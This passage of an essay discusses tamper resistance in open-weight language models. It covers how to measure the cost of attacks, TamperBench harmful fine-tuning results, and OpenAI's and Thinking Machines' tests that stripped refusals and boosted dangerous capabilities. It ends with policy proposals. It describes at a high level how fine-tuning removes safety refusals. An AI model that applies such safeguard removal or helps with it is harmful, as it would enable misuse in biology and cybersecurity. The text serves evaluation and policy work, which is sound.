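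A few failed attacks prove little. If k independent runs of an attack all fail, the chance of success in each run could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

at 95 percent confidence. For five runs that is 45 percent, and an attacker who could try ten times would then almost certainly succeed. For 40 runs it is 7 percent. A search over settings such as TamperBench's doesn't repeat one attack 40 times, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly, but a tester could rerun the best few settings with new seeds.

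Tamper resistance means how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard, so a test should report the effort as well as the harm. One could define it as the cheapest successful attack,

C = min cost(a), over attacks a with H(a) ≥ h and K(a) ≥ (1 − r)K₀

where H(a) is the harm score after attack a, K(a) is the remaining ability, h is the level of harm that counts as a failure, r is the largest loss of ability an attacker would accept, and K₀ is the ability of the undefended model. Cost should include data and expertise as well as computing time. Any search finds only an upper limit on C, because someone may later find a cheaper attack. TamperBench reports the greatest harm at the end of each search, while O'Brien and colleagues report how long a defence lasted. A developer needs both.

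Testing robustness to random noise cannot replace these tests, because Llama 2 tolerates noise but not harmful fine-tuning. The reverse also occurs, since SpecDef's models resist ordinary fine-tuning but not rounding. Noise tests are still useful for predicting whether a model will keep refusing harmful requests after compression or other accidental changes.

The same tests could help answer the question about barriers. TamperBench's main experiment involves about 6,700 fine-tuned models, from 40 trials for each combination of 21 models and eight kinds of fine-tuning. Blending the weights of even a few dozen of these with the weights of their starting models, and measuring the loss of each blend, would supply the missing loss curves.

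### What developers tested before release

Two developers have published tests in which they fine-tuned their own open-weight models for harm. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The paper explains that the usual evaluations examine only the released version of a model, while a determined attacker may train it further. OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it used hacking challenges.

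The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold for risk in both areas. According to the published abstract, gpt-oss might add slightly to what was possible in biology with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

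*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes a similar but less demanding test of the company's Inkling models. The company trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on dangerous knowledge and hacking, where they did no better than existing open-weight models. It concludes that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard", as TamperBench also suggests. However, the report describes training only for compliance, whereas OpenAI also tried to increase its model's dangerous abilities. Training for compliance reveals what a model already knows, but not what an attacker could add with specialised data.

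Both companies assume that an attacker can remove refusal, and they test how dangerous the resulting model would be, not how well the original resists tampering. This is sensible given how easily refusal can be removed. But when each release is compared with existing open-weight models, a series of small increases in capability can all pass while the level that counts as acceptable keeps rising. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It proposes to widen access in stages, from monitored use through an interface, to fine-tuning on the company's own servers, to open weights. The company can withdraw access at any stage before the last.

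Tests of tamper resistance appear to be rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering evaluations, and names gpt-oss as the only model known to have been tested with harmful fine-tuning before release. Inkling now seems to be another.

### What policy proposals ask of developers

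The proposals differ mainly on whether a developer should have to show anything before publishing weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the proposal closest to the experiments above, says that assessing the worst-case risk of an open-weight model requires studying it under malicious fine-tuning. It also warns that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside researchers test them.

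Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that a model's openness should depend on demonstrated safety, with full release only if credible evidence shows that the developer can mitigate the risks. They describe the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary guide. It encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model, because downloaded models are hard to monitor.

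In the United States, by contrast, the government's voluntary testing framework exempts American open-weight models and applies only to closed American models with leading hacking abilities, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). By then, more than 270 organisations had signed a letter against premature restrictions, as EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* reports. Its signatories argue that downloadable models widen access and give users more control. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor for open weights, meaning protection from liability under set conditions.

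Competition with China motivates much of this debate. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. He cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Requirements in one country would not bind developers elsewhere. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

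A rule requiring models to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning would exclude every model in TamperBench. Developers could comply much more easily with a rule that required them to fine-tune the model for harm themselves, publish the settings and cost of the strongest attack, and decide whether to release the original model as if they were releasing the harmful version. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have already done part of this voluntarily.
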